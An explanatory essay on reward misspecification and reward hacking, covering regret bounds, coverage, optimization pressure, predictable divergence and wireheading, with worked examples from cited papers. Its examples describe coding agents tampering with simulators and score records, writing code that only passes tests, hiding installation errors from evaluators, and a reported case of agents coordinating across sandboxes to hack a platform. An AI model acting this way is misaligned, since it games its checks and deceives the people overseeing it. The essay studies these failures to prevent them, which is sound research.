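The best real example is an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that the agent was being rewarded for using the ladder as an end in itself.

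They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on choices between therapists' transcripts. Treatment starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, the AI could earn more reward by repeating the easy exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave. The provider could fix this once it noticed, but the AI might then start repeating another intermediate step.

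An environment is vulnerable when states with high reward are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to occupy often. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real rewards. It is not yet known whether the same sensitivity is common in practice.

### How much information a safe reward must carry

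Designers can correct a mistake once they have seen it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to communicate in advance to avoid disaster. They study "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the reward without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

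One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so the tests still pass, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid this plan but could not list every similar one beforehand.

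The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines, on a scale where U runs from −1 to 1:

- The contemporary value is the best expected utility of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about U. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller simply falls over, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected utility from fully optimizing a reward that carries no information about the environment or U. A superintelligent robot pursuing random numbers might rearrange the world into something people would not recognize.

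Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be much higher. Their safety threshold is a utility level chosen between the two, and they count any performance below it as catastrophic.

They also define the attainability of an outcome, which is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring the outcome about. Since the designer doesn't know the environment, they average this over the possible environments. If the agent performs at or above the safety threshold, then under the paper's assumptions

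information in R about U ≥ D(p, q) / a

Here p is the safety threshold, a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and q is a baseline term, equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different a coin with probability p of heads is from one with probability q:

D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

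With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. If the highest attainability of any outcome is one in a million, the reward must carry at least 2.3 million bits of information about U.

A simplified version of the paper's proof shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe, the rest are unsafe, and all of them are sorted at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to bring about outcomes from only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. The reward must therefore have a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in every group. Raising that chance from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in total. Marklund and colleagues compare the result to a contingency plan, which needs a new safe outcome each time an earlier choice turns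 out to be unattainable.

A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so this designer would need at least 2.3 million human comparisons, which is a large but not absurd number. Shrinking the baseline term to one in a million changes little, since D is still only about 9 bits. Attainability matters far more, since reducing it to one in a trillion raises the original requirement to 2.3 trillion bits. In the paper's coding example, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of them. They offer these figures as illustrations, not measurements.

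### The assumptions behind the bound

The theorem assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the utility of one tells you nothing about the others. Human judgements are correlated, since someone who objects to an altered score record in one repository will also object to one in the next.

Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, which they call cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same utility, and the utilities of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but *a* is now the attainability of a cell, meaning the chance that the agent can bring about at least one of its outcomes. They argue that this chance may still be tiny. If actions have deterministic results, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no more attainable than a single outcome.

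The argument depends heavily on that last condition. If a cell instead contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent has a 63 percent chance of being able to bring about at least one of them, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 3.7 bits. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues call their version extreme and leave a fuller treatment to future work.

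The bound also becomes small if the agent can reliably bring about at least one particular outcome or cell. The invented coding agent with five possible outcomes can nearly always leave the code unchanged, so with a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the bound would require only 2 or 3 bits. The theorem is a serious obstacle only where the designer cannot count on any particular kind of outcome being available.

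Another assumption is that U is independent of what the agent can bring about. This fails if the outcomes people like are unusually easy to achieve, as outcomes close to present conditions might be. In the extreme case, every attainable outcome is safe, so any reward works and the designer need not communicate anything. The designer gets no such help if harmful outcomes are easier to achieve.

### Weak optimization and a poor proxy

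The same paper proves a more hopeful converse, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. For any nonzero limit on how much information a designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit improves on the contemporary value if the agent optimizes the proxy weakly enough. The result requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true utility, since otherwise weak optimization could not favor better ones.

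Marklund and colleagues model weak optimization by multiplying each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × expected R), where λ is the optimization pressure, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The proof uses a reward made of a scaled-down copy of U plus independent random noise. A little pressure favours policies that are better on average, but a lot of pressure can select the policies whose rewards the noise inflates most.

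The coding agent shows the same pattern. Suppose that at first it makes no change on 50 percent of tasks, a partial fix on 30 percent and a full fix on 19 percent, and on the remaining 1 percent it writes code that only satisfies the tests. Each outcome has the same proxy reward and true utility as before.

| Optimization pressure (λ) | Expected true utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
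| 5 | −3.3 |

At λ = 1, the agent mostly produces full fixes. As λ rises, the extra point for code that only satisfies the tests shifts the agent towards producing that code, and expected utility falls towards the code's utility of −5.

The theorem doesn't specify how much optimization pressure to use, and the right amount depends on errors the designer may not know about. Suppose the agent also starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of altering the score record, which earns a proxy reward of 100. At λ = 1 it now alters the record almost every time, because the factor of e¹⁰⁰ far outweighs the low initial probability. In practice, developers limit optimization by penalizing departures from a reference policy or by stopping training early. Either method also limits how useful the AI can become.

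### Updating the reward during use

Marklund and colleagues suggest reducing the risk without giving up capability by learning people's preferences while the AI is in use. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that was unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant food too.

In the version of the proof with a million groups, a reward fixed in advance has to cover every group, which takes at least 2.3 million bits. Once the agent knows which group it can reach, people need to judge only the outcomes in that group, and the minimum falls to 2.3 bits. The bound no longer applies, because the reward now depends on the environment.

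This works only if the agent asks before it does serious damage. Van Roy writes that the field still needs methods that can do this at scale. People must also be able to judge the outcomes the agent asks about.

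## Working out which states the AI can reach

Under the standard of agreement on reachable states, errors in situations that the AI can't bring about don't count, because they do no harm. This standard is much weaker than agreement everywhere, and a designer can need far less information to meet it. But whether a reward meets it depends on the particular AI, so a developer who changes the model, its tools or its permissions has to check the reward again.

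### Why regret is at most twice the error

The rule that regret is at most twice the largest error holds even when the error is measured only over the policies available to the AI. If the expected returns under R and U differ by at most ε for each of these policies, an AI that follows the policy with the highest expected return under R has a regret of at most 2ε.

Splitting the regret into two parts shows which errors matter. Call the policy that the AI follows "chosen" and the available policy with the highest expected U "best", and let the error of a policy be its expected R minus its expected U. Then

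regret = U(best) − U(chosen) = [R(best) − R(chosen)] + [error(chosen) − error(best)]

The first bracket is zero or negative, because no available policy has a higher R than the chosen one. The second is at most ε − (−ε), or 2ε. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step to derive a limit on regret from the error of a learned reward.

The second bracket is often a tighter limit than 2ε, because it involves the errors of only two policies. If R overrates both by the same amount, the errors cancel. For the coding agent, the limits compare with the actual regret as follows:

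| Outcomes the agent can bring about | ε | 2ε | error(chosen) − error(best) | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, partial fix, full fix | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus code that only satisfies the tests | 15 | 30 | 16 | 15 |
| All five | 120 | 240 | 121 | 30 |

The loss is sometimes exactly twice the error in the reward. For example, an error of 5 can give a policy worth 10 and a policy worth 0 the same reward of 5. The AI may then choose the worthless policy and lose 10.

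This guarantee still holds when the agent can mix outcomes, because the error of a mixture is a weighted average of the errors of its parts and so never exceeds the largest of them. Under the strict test for hackability, by contrast, the missing point on the full fix made R hackable once the agent could mix outcomes. If training is imperfect and leaves the AI's expected R within δ of the highest available, its regret is still at most 2ε + δ.

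Small errors at each step can still produce a large ε. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 at every step adds up to as much as 10 over a long task, which allows a regret of 20.

### How likely the AI is to get there

An AI's attempt to reach a state usually has some probability of success. Suppose the coding agent's attempts to alter the score record succeed with probability p, and a failed attempt ends the task with the code unchanged. An attempt then has an expected reward of 100p, which is less than the 9 points for a full fix as long as p is below 9 percent. A barrier that stops 95 percent of attempts would therefore be good enough, even though the agent could still sometimes alter the record.

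The same barrier fails if the agent can still fix the bug after a failed attempt. Trying first and then fixing the bug earns 100p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 91p, which is more than 9 whenever p is above zero, so the agent always tries. Its regret is 30p, which is 1.5 points per task when p is 5 percent. If it can make ten independent attempts on each task, its chance of success rises to 40 percent and its regret to 12 points. To judge whether a state is reachable, an auditor needs to know how strong the barrier is, how often the agent can try, and how much reward it loses when it fails.

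### The dispute over outer alignment

Definitions of outer alignment differ on whether a reward has to be right for any AI or only for the one at hand. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who helped introduce the term, calls an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it is aligned, given perfect optimization and unlimited data. This definition is meant to depend only on the objective, not on the particulars of a real training run, such as how the model generalizes to inputs unlike those it trained on.

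Critics replied that generalization still matters even with unlimited data. John Wentworth argued that a model can fail after training on any number of examples if later inputs come from a different source. Hubinger meant the data to include every input a model ever receives, in training and in deployment. Wentworth objected that the proportions of different inputs would still matter, because a model may do better on common inputs at the expense of rare ones.

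Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked whether Hubinger meant the inputs a model actually receives or those it could receive. On the first reading, a model could pass by memorizing a finite list of answers. Ngo also asked what the ideal policy would be optimal for, given that the world keeps changing. Hubinger conceded that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

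Ngo's most direct criticism of including generalization in outer alignment targeted Wentworth's definition, under which the objective and the training environment are judged together. Because no training environment is identical to the real world, Ngo argued, practically every failure in deployment would then count as a failure of outer alignment.

Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* classifies failures rather than rewards, looking at cases where a trained policy acts competently but badly in a new environment. The failure is outer (reward misspecification) if the original reward function would give the behaviour a high score, and inner (goal misgeneralization) if it would give a low one. This test works when the new environment resembles the old one. After a large change, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and the diagnosis depends on which one people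 pick. For example, there is no obvious way to apply a reward based on test results when a company asks its coding agent which product features to drop. Ngo therefore also suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the rewards were at fault.

Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, defines outer alignment on the training distribution, the mix of situations that arise in training. A reward is outer aligned if some aligned policy earns a higher average reward there than any unaligned policy. This is easier to investigate than perfect optimization over the whole world. But almost no reward could meet the definition if it is read literally, because an unaligned policy could copy the aligned one throughout training and misbehave later. The definition works only if policies are counted as aligned or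 unaligned by their behaviour in training.

That reading also has a drawback. One participant in the earlier debate described a grid world whose reward function gives 100 points for stepping on lava, although no training map contains any. The reward has no visible fault on the training maps, but a policy that later walks into lava is still maximizing it.

The definition closest to the standard of reachable states comes from a comment under the essay *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*. It requires that outcomes would be good enough if "our actual AI maximized this reward to the best of its abilities", so only that AI's real capabilities and access count. The commenter restricts the definition this way for two reasons. First, the AIs that matter most will have limited abilities and may not even be smarter than humans. Second, some oversight methods use the AI itself to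 inform the human evaluator, and an evaluator who learns everything one AI knows may still miss what a different AI knows.

These definitions can give different results for the same reward. Suppose the company adds hidden tests, so that code written only to pass the visible tests scores badly. The score record is locked during training and writable in deployment, but the agent isn't skilled enough to alter it.

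| Definition | Policies that count | Situations that count | Verdict on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Ideal ones | All those the AI ever meets | Fails, since an ideal policy alters the record |
| Hilton | All | Training | Passes |
| The comment | Those within this AI's abilities | Those this AI can bring about | Passes until the agent learns to alter the record |

The essay above the comment describes a similar puzzle, in which an AI trained to answer questions kidnaps people and makes them ask easy ones. Its reward was right for answering questions but didn't penalize kidnapping, so people disagree about whether to blame the reward or the training. The essay proposes that developers decide in advance what the reward and the training are each responsible for.

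The 2ε bound applies directly to the comment's definition, since both cover only the policies available to one AI. That helps anyone setting a standard, but the definition is difficult to use in practice because developers must choose the reward before training, when they don't yet know what the trained AI will be able to do.

### Data, training and deployment

Checking a reward on reachable states requires distinguishing three sets of states. Suppose the company trains a reward model on ratings of an old agent's work, uses it to train a new agent, and then installs that agent on customers' computers.

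- The states in the reward's training data are those that the raters judged, such as finished repairs by the old agent.
- The states visited in training are those that the new agent actually entered while the reward model was scoring it.
- The states reachable in deployment are those that the new agent could bring about on a customer's computer, whether or not it ever does.

Raters judge one set of states, the agent reaches another in training, and it reaches a third in deployment. None of these sets has to contain the others. The raters may have judged expert repairs that the new agent can't match. During training, the agent may discover code that no rater saw and that only satisfies the tests. A customer may give the agent access to a payment system that appears in neither the ratings nor the training tasks.

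If the agent visits a state in training that the reward model overrates, the training algorithm reinforces the behavior that led there. An error in a state that the agent never visits in training can't have this effect, because the reward model never scores that state. It matters later only if the agent has learned to seek high reward, or if its habits happen to lead there. Even then, the agent can't deliberately exploit an error it can't predict.

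### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model by its average error on data similar to its training data. The 2ε bound instead requires a limit on the model's error for every available policy. A reward model can have a low average error while the policy trained on it has high regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Lukas Fluri and colleagues, calls this an error-regret mismatch.

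Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough average error ensures low regret. But they also found that, for any fixed average error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. How low the error must be depends on how rarely the data include the worst behaviour. If an outcome makes up one in a million examples, an average error of 0.0001 still allows an error of 100 on that outcome. Fluri and colleagues also found that the problem can persist when training penalizes departures from a reference policy.

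Collecting more varied data helps only up to a point. Suppose there are 10,000 different ways to write code that only satisfies the tests. Whatever data the company collects, at least one of those ways will make up no more than a ten-thousandth of it.

Coverage measures how well the data represent what a policy does. Lee and colleagues define it for a policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt. For each prompt, they divide 1 by the probability that the reference policy, which produced the data, gives that same response. The coverage coefficient C is the average of the results over all prompts, so a high C means poor coverage. If the reference policy gives that response 1 percent of the time on every prompt, C is 100.

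In the coding example, suppose the reference policy produced the five outcomes at the following rates:

| Outcome | Share of the data | C | Error (R − U) | Contribution to mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial fix | 30% | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Full fix | About 20% | 5 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Code that only satisfies the tests | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | +15 | 0.0225 |
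| Altered score record | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | +120 | 0.0144 |

The mean squared error is about 0.24, and 84 percent of it comes from the outdated test that takes a point off the full fix. An engineer trying to reduce the average error would repair that test first. The average would fall sharply, but the altered record would still be the outcome with the highest reward.

The table also explains why guarantees based on average error contain a square root. If all of the squared error came from one outcome, the error on that outcome would be

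√(C × mean squared error)

Using the altered record's own contribution, this is √(1,000,000 × 0.0144), or 120. If C is a hundred times as high, the same average error can include a mistake ten times as large.

### Lower bounds on regret

Two theorems show that no clever method of using the reward can avoid this dependence in the worst case. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a system that draws responses from a reference model and uses an imperfect reward model to choose among them. Their definition of coverage also allows for policies that randomize. For any method of choosing, and any C of at least 16 that the reference model permits, there is a case in which

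regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

The C in this formula describes the good policy that regret is measured against. A reward model can therefore fail by overrating bad responses, and also by not identifying good ones because the reference model rarely produces them.

Lee and colleagues proved a related bound in September 2026 for a developer who learns from N rated examples. The developer considers a set of candidate reward models, none of which may be exactly right. Let m be the mean squared error of the best candidate, K the number of candidates and R_max the top of the reward scale. Whatever the learning method, there are cases in which

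expected regret ≥ 1/48 × (√(C × m) + R_max × √(C × log₂ K / N))

The second term shrinks as the number of ratings grows, but the first doesn't. Both double when C quadruples.

The bound is more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting how large it will be. On a reward scale from 0 to 1 with C = 100, the theorem allows m to be at most 1/3,200, so the regret guaranteed by the first term is less than 0.004. The bound also describes the worst case, and which case is worst may change as N grows. In the cases that Lee and colleagues construct, the largest error of the matching candidate is √(2 × C × m), so the first term is proportional to that error, which agrees with the 2ε bound. When coverage is poor, the average error can be small even though the largest error is large, and the largest error limits what the developer can achieve.

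A developer can reduce the coverage needed by subtracting a penalty from the reward of poorly covered policies, an approach called pessimism. Lee and colleagues analyse a penalty of √(C − 1) times a limit on the root-mean-square error, which is about 0.49 in the coding example. With this penalty, the full fix scores about 8, code that only satisfies the tests scores about −39, and the altered record scores about −387, so the agent chooses the full fix. The penalty also lowers the guaranteed limit on regret from about 970 to about 2, because the guarantee then depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, rather than on the worst-covered response that any candidate reward might rank first. The method needs the reference policy's probabilities and a trustworthy limit on the average error, but Lee and colleagues warn that a safe limit may be too crude to be useful.

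### When good coverage is not enough

Lee and colleagues also construct a case where the data cover every response well, but the better-fitting reward model still leads to the wrong choice of response. The following example multiplies their numbers by eight and uses an invented setting. A careful repair method is worth one point more than a quick one on every bug, but the old agent used the careful method mostly on hard bugs.

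| | Careful method | Quick method |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 7 (used on 25%) | 6 (used on 75%) |
| Hard bug | 1 (used on 75%) | 0 (used on 25%) |
| Average in the data | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Easy and hard bugs are equally common, and each candidate reward model scores a method the same on both. One candidate gives each method its average rating, 4.5 for the quick method and 2.5 for the other, and has a mean squared error of 6.75. The second candidate gives the quick method 0 and the other 1, and its error is 18. The first candidate fits the ratings better but ranks the quick method higher, so an agent that maximizes it loses a point on every bug. C never exceeds 4 in this example.

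Comparing repairs of the same bug solves this problem. The careful method is then always one point better, so a reward model that fits these differences ranks the methods correctly. Lee and colleagues tested this approach on real language-model responses to 1,000 prompts. With 512 responses per training prompt, fitting differences lowered regret by 10 to 24 percent. In other settings, fitting the ratings themselves worked better, particularly when the data contained few useful comparisons.

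### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

If a company can get only a few expert ratings, it can collect them on outputs that a trained AI might produce instead of outputs that are common now. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a way to do this. They consider all rewards within a set distance of the current proxy, and the model that training on each would produce. They sample each output in proportion to the highest probability that any of these models gives it. They call this envelope sampling and prove that it gives the best worst-case coverage of that set of models.

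They show the advantage of envelope sampling in a simple example. A model has one good output and 100 bad ones, and the proxy mistakenly ranks the bad ones higher. The bad outputs together appear once in 1,000 samples from the starting model. Experts rate a sample of outputs, and the developer corrects the proxy only on those outputs. By their formulas, with at least 95 percent probability, 70,000 ratings of the starting model's outputs would leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit, while about 1,540 ratings from envelope sampling would correct every error.

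In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, correcting the proxy on the starting model's outputs didn't stop reward hacking, but envelope sampling reduced it. The method assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the proxy, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically can't verify. Envelope sampling matters most when optimization is strong enough to make rare outputs common, because under weaker training, errors on outputs that are very improbable at the start may have little effect.

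### How new abilities enlarge the set

An AI can become able to reach more states even if its reward stays the same, as the coding agent did when it gained skill and write access. More time or attempts can make an unlikely outcome likely, and several agents together may reach states that none could reach alone. A customer can also connect an agent to a new system without the developer knowing, which can give the agent more states to reach.

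Regret can rise without the agent's behaviour getting worse. Suppose the agent becomes able to redesign a faulty module, which has a true utility of 14 but scores only 8 points. The agent still chooses the full fix, which has a true utility of 10 and scores 9. Its regret rises from 0 to 4 because a better option now exists, but the company is no worse off. A developer who tracks regret should therefore also track true utility, to distinguish missed opportunities from damage.

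Estimates of which states an AI can reach may be badly wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents were running in separate sandboxes. A reward check that assumed each sandbox was sealed would therefore have left out states the agents reached.

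One demonstration proves that a state is reachable, but failed attempts can't prove that it isn't, because the testers may have lacked an idea that the AI will have later or given it too little time. Wrongly treating a state as reachable wastes some checking effort, but if a developer wrongly leaves one out, the 2ε bound no longer holds and the error in that state may be of any size. Developers are therefore safer counting a state as reachable unless there is a specific reason why the AI can't get there, such as a missing network connection, and checking that reason again whenever the AI or its access changes.

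## Checking whether the AI can predict the reward's errors

The standard of no predictable divergence tolerates large errors in states the AI can reach, as long as the AI can't tell in advance which way they will go. For every such state, it requires that

the AI's expected reward = the AI's expected true utility

where both expectations use everything the AI knows when it chooses. For example, a reward that is always wrong by 10 points meets the standard if the AI thinks it equally likely to be too high or too low.

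When the standard holds, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility, so the AI does as well as the best policy that uses the same information. The 2ε limit on regret still applies, but ε is now the largest error that the AI expects from any available policy, rather than the largest that can occur. An AI with false beliefs may still choose badly, but it would make the same choice if it maximized true utility directly.

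Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a similar aim. If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one people would prefer. He considers this much more realistic than a reward that captures people's preferences perfectly, at least if computing the reward can take far more work than running the agent.

### Two fixes and a hidden coin

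Suppose a coding agent must choose between two fixes for a bug. The sound fix has a true utility of 7 and the faulty fix has a true utility of −5. Before each task, the scorer tosses a fair coin to determine which fix's score gains 10 points and which loses 10.

| Coin | Reward for the sound fix | Reward for the faulty fix |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 17 | −15 |
| Tails | −3 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | −5 |

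An agent that can't see the coin expects 7 points from the sound fix and −5 from the faulty one, so it always chooses the sound fix and gets a true utility of 7. An agent that can see the coin chooses the sound fix on heads and the faulty fix on tails. Its average reward is 11 rather than 7, but its average true utility is only 1.

Both agents have the same reward function, with every score off by exactly 10 points, and they differ only in the information they have. A test of average error would therefore give the same result in both situations.

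An agent can also have partial information, such as a clue that matches the coin 80 percent of the time. When the clue points to tails, the agent expects the sound fix's score to be 6 points too low and the faulty fix's score to be 6 points too high, so it expects each to score 1 point. With a less reliable clue, the agent always chooses the sound fix. If the clue is even slightly more reliable, the agent chooses the faulty fix whenever the clue points to tails, and its average true utility drops from 7 to 1.

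An auditor can look for predictable errors on tasks where experts have established the true utility. The auditor trains a program to predict R − U from the information the AI has when it chooses. A copy of the AI is a natural choice, because the AI's weights hold much of what it knows. If the program's predictions are more accurate than chance, the reward fails the standard. If they aren't, the AI might still be able to predict errors that the program missed, or errors in situations outside the test.

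### What the evaluator has to know

Christiano argued in 2016 that when a reward comes from an evaluator's judgement, the evaluator has to know at least as much as the agent about what is good. If the evaluator is better informed, the agent's best option is to treat the evaluator's estimate of an action's quality as an estimate of its real quality.

An evaluator can be smarter than the agent in general and still fail to judge its work correctly. Christiano imagines an agent that draws a picture by copying an existing one with some changes, although the user wanted original work. The agent needs to have seen only one picture, but an evaluator must compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying. The agent has an advantage in judging its own work because it has access to the process that produced it.

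The law of iterated expectations makes the argument exact. Suppose the reward is the evaluator's best estimate of true utility, and the evaluator's information includes everything the agent knows. Then

E[R | agent's information] = E[ E[U | evaluator's information] | agent's information ] = E[U | agent's information]

The second step holds because the average of a better-informed person's estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the estimate one would make without the extra information.

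For example, an agent might think its fix has a 60 percent chance of working. A working fix is worth 10 and a broken one −5, so the agent's expected utility is 4. The evaluator knows all this and also runs a test. 90 percent of working fixes pass the test, as do 15 percent of broken ones.

| Extra test | Agent's probability of this result | Evaluator's belief that the fix works | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
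| Pass | 60% | 90% | 8.5 |
| Fail | 40% | 15% | −2.75 |

The agent's expected reward is 0.6 × 8.5 − 0.4 × 2.75 = 4, which equals its expected utility. The final reward may differ a lot from what the agent expected, but the agent can't predict whether it will be higher or lower.

This result also requires a common prior, which means that the agent and the evaluator would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Suppose the evaluator is too optimistic and initially gives the fix an 80 percent chance of working. The possible rewards become 9.4 and −0.2, and an agent that still puts the chance at 60 percent expects a reward of about 5.6. That agent would wrongly choose the fix, which is worth 4, over a correctly scored repair worth 5. The systematic rater errors that Yudkowsky describes violate the standard in the same way.

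In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) use the same law to bound the damage when agreement is only approximate. They replace true utility with its expected value given everything the agent has seen and done. They define misalignment as the average size of the gap between this expected utility and the utility the agent pursues, on a common scale. They prove that a policy's true value is at least its value by the agent's own measure, minus the misalignment.

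Their measure is stricter than the standard of no predictable divergence. The record of what the agent has seen can include the rewards themselves, so the measure counts errors that the agent discovers only afterwards. In the coin example, before any rescaling, the measure would give a 10-point gap even for the agent that can't see the coin, although the gap never affects that agent's choice.

### When the AI knows more than the evaluator

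A reward equal to human-expected utility can be correct on average and still fail the standard. Suppose evaluators see only whether code passes its tests. Of the old agent's passing code, 80 percent was a full fix, worth 10 points, and 20 percent only satisfied the tests, worth −5 points. The evaluators accurately estimate that passing code is worth 7 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), and the company uses that as the reward.

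A new agent knows which kind of code it is writing. Its attempts at a full fix pass 90 percent of the time and otherwise earn nothing, so each has an expected reward of 6.3 and an expected utility of 9. Code that only satisfies the tests always passes, with a reward of 7 and a utility of −5. The agent chooses the second option and loses 14 points of true utility, although the evaluators made no mistake about the old agent's work.

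The evaluators may eventually notice that nearly all passing code is now bad, and lower their estimate to −5. The new estimate is right on average for the agent's current behaviour, but any full fix would also get −5, so the agent does best by leaving the code unchanged.

Lang and colleagues proved that training on partial views leads to two kinds of failure. They compare the policy that looks best to the evaluator with the truly best policy, and assume that each state always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is worse in truth, it must show at least one of these faults:

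- Deceptive inflation: the policy makes the evaluator overestimate it more, and so looks better than the best policy.
- Overjustification: the policy gives up true utility to stop the evaluator underestimating it.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If a policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse, this difference is larger for it than for the best policy. It must therefore have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both.

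In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may also try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure costs 5. The agent can suppress error messages, which costs a further point if the installation fails. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent never tried to install it or that it hid a failure. With a 50 percent chance of success and an evaluator who considers both explanations equally likely, the options compare as follows:

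| Choice | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The trained agent hides its errors. It would install openly only if the evaluator thought a silent log was more than 83 percent likely to conceal a failure.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. If the installation has only a 10 percent chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that silence conceals a failure would rate stopping at −4.4. The trained agent therefore attempts the installation openly, for a true return of −2.5, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true return by 3.5 points compared with stopping.

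### Restricting the AI to consistent actions

An agent that can alter its own reward signal has an extreme form of private knowledge, because it can predict that the signal will be high whatever the true utility is. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the incentive for this tampering, which they call wireheading. They forbid any action after which the agent's predictions of reward and utility would differ, rather than correcting the reward.

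In their model the agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. An evaluator assigns the state its true utility, but tampering may change the number before the agent receives it. The agent doesn't know the true utility function, and uses the reward it receives as evidence about it. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of state s is r, according to the agent's prior beliefs about which utility function is correct.

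An action is consistency-preserving if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the agent thinks the action could lead to. Suppose the coding agent is certain that it would get a reward of 100 for altering the score record, but thinks it very unlikely that people value an altered record at 100. For the resulting state s, B(100 | s) is then 1 and C(100 | s) is close to 0, so the rule forbids altering the record.

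The rule is a strict version of the no-predictable-divergence standard, applied to actions. If the distributions of reward and utility match in every state, then expected reward equals expected utility, which is all the standard requires.

The no-wireheading theorem concerns an agent that chooses the best consistency-preserving action. Everitt and Hutter define the value of an action a as

V(a) = sum over s, r and u of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

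Here C(u | s, r) is the agent's belief that u is the true utility function after it receives reward r in state s. By Bayes' rule this equals C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). If the action is consistency-preserving, B(r | s) cancels the C(r | s) in the denominator. The remaining terms C(r | s, u) add up to 1 over all rewards, which leaves

V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The agent now gains nothing from a high reward signal in itself, and prefers whichever state is best according to its current beliefs about utility. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't choose an action to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

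Without the restriction, the agent might tamper with the evidence about what people want. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess agent thinks losing has a two-thirds chance of having a utility of −1 and a one-third chance of having a utility of 1. A neutral position has a utility of 0 either way. The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward at 1, which it treats as proof that losing is good. The restriction forbids this because the agent had predicted only a one-third chance that losing would give a reward of 1. Losing without tampering has an expected utility of −1/3, so the restricted agent prefers the neutral position.

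The theorem assumes that B and C already agree in every state without tampering, that at least one consistency-preserving action exists, and that tampering doesn't happen by accident. The restriction doesn't rule out all faulty sensors. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where the reward would be 0 anyway. The agent must also give little weight to utility functions that value tampering for its own sake, since a high reward would always seem to confirm them.

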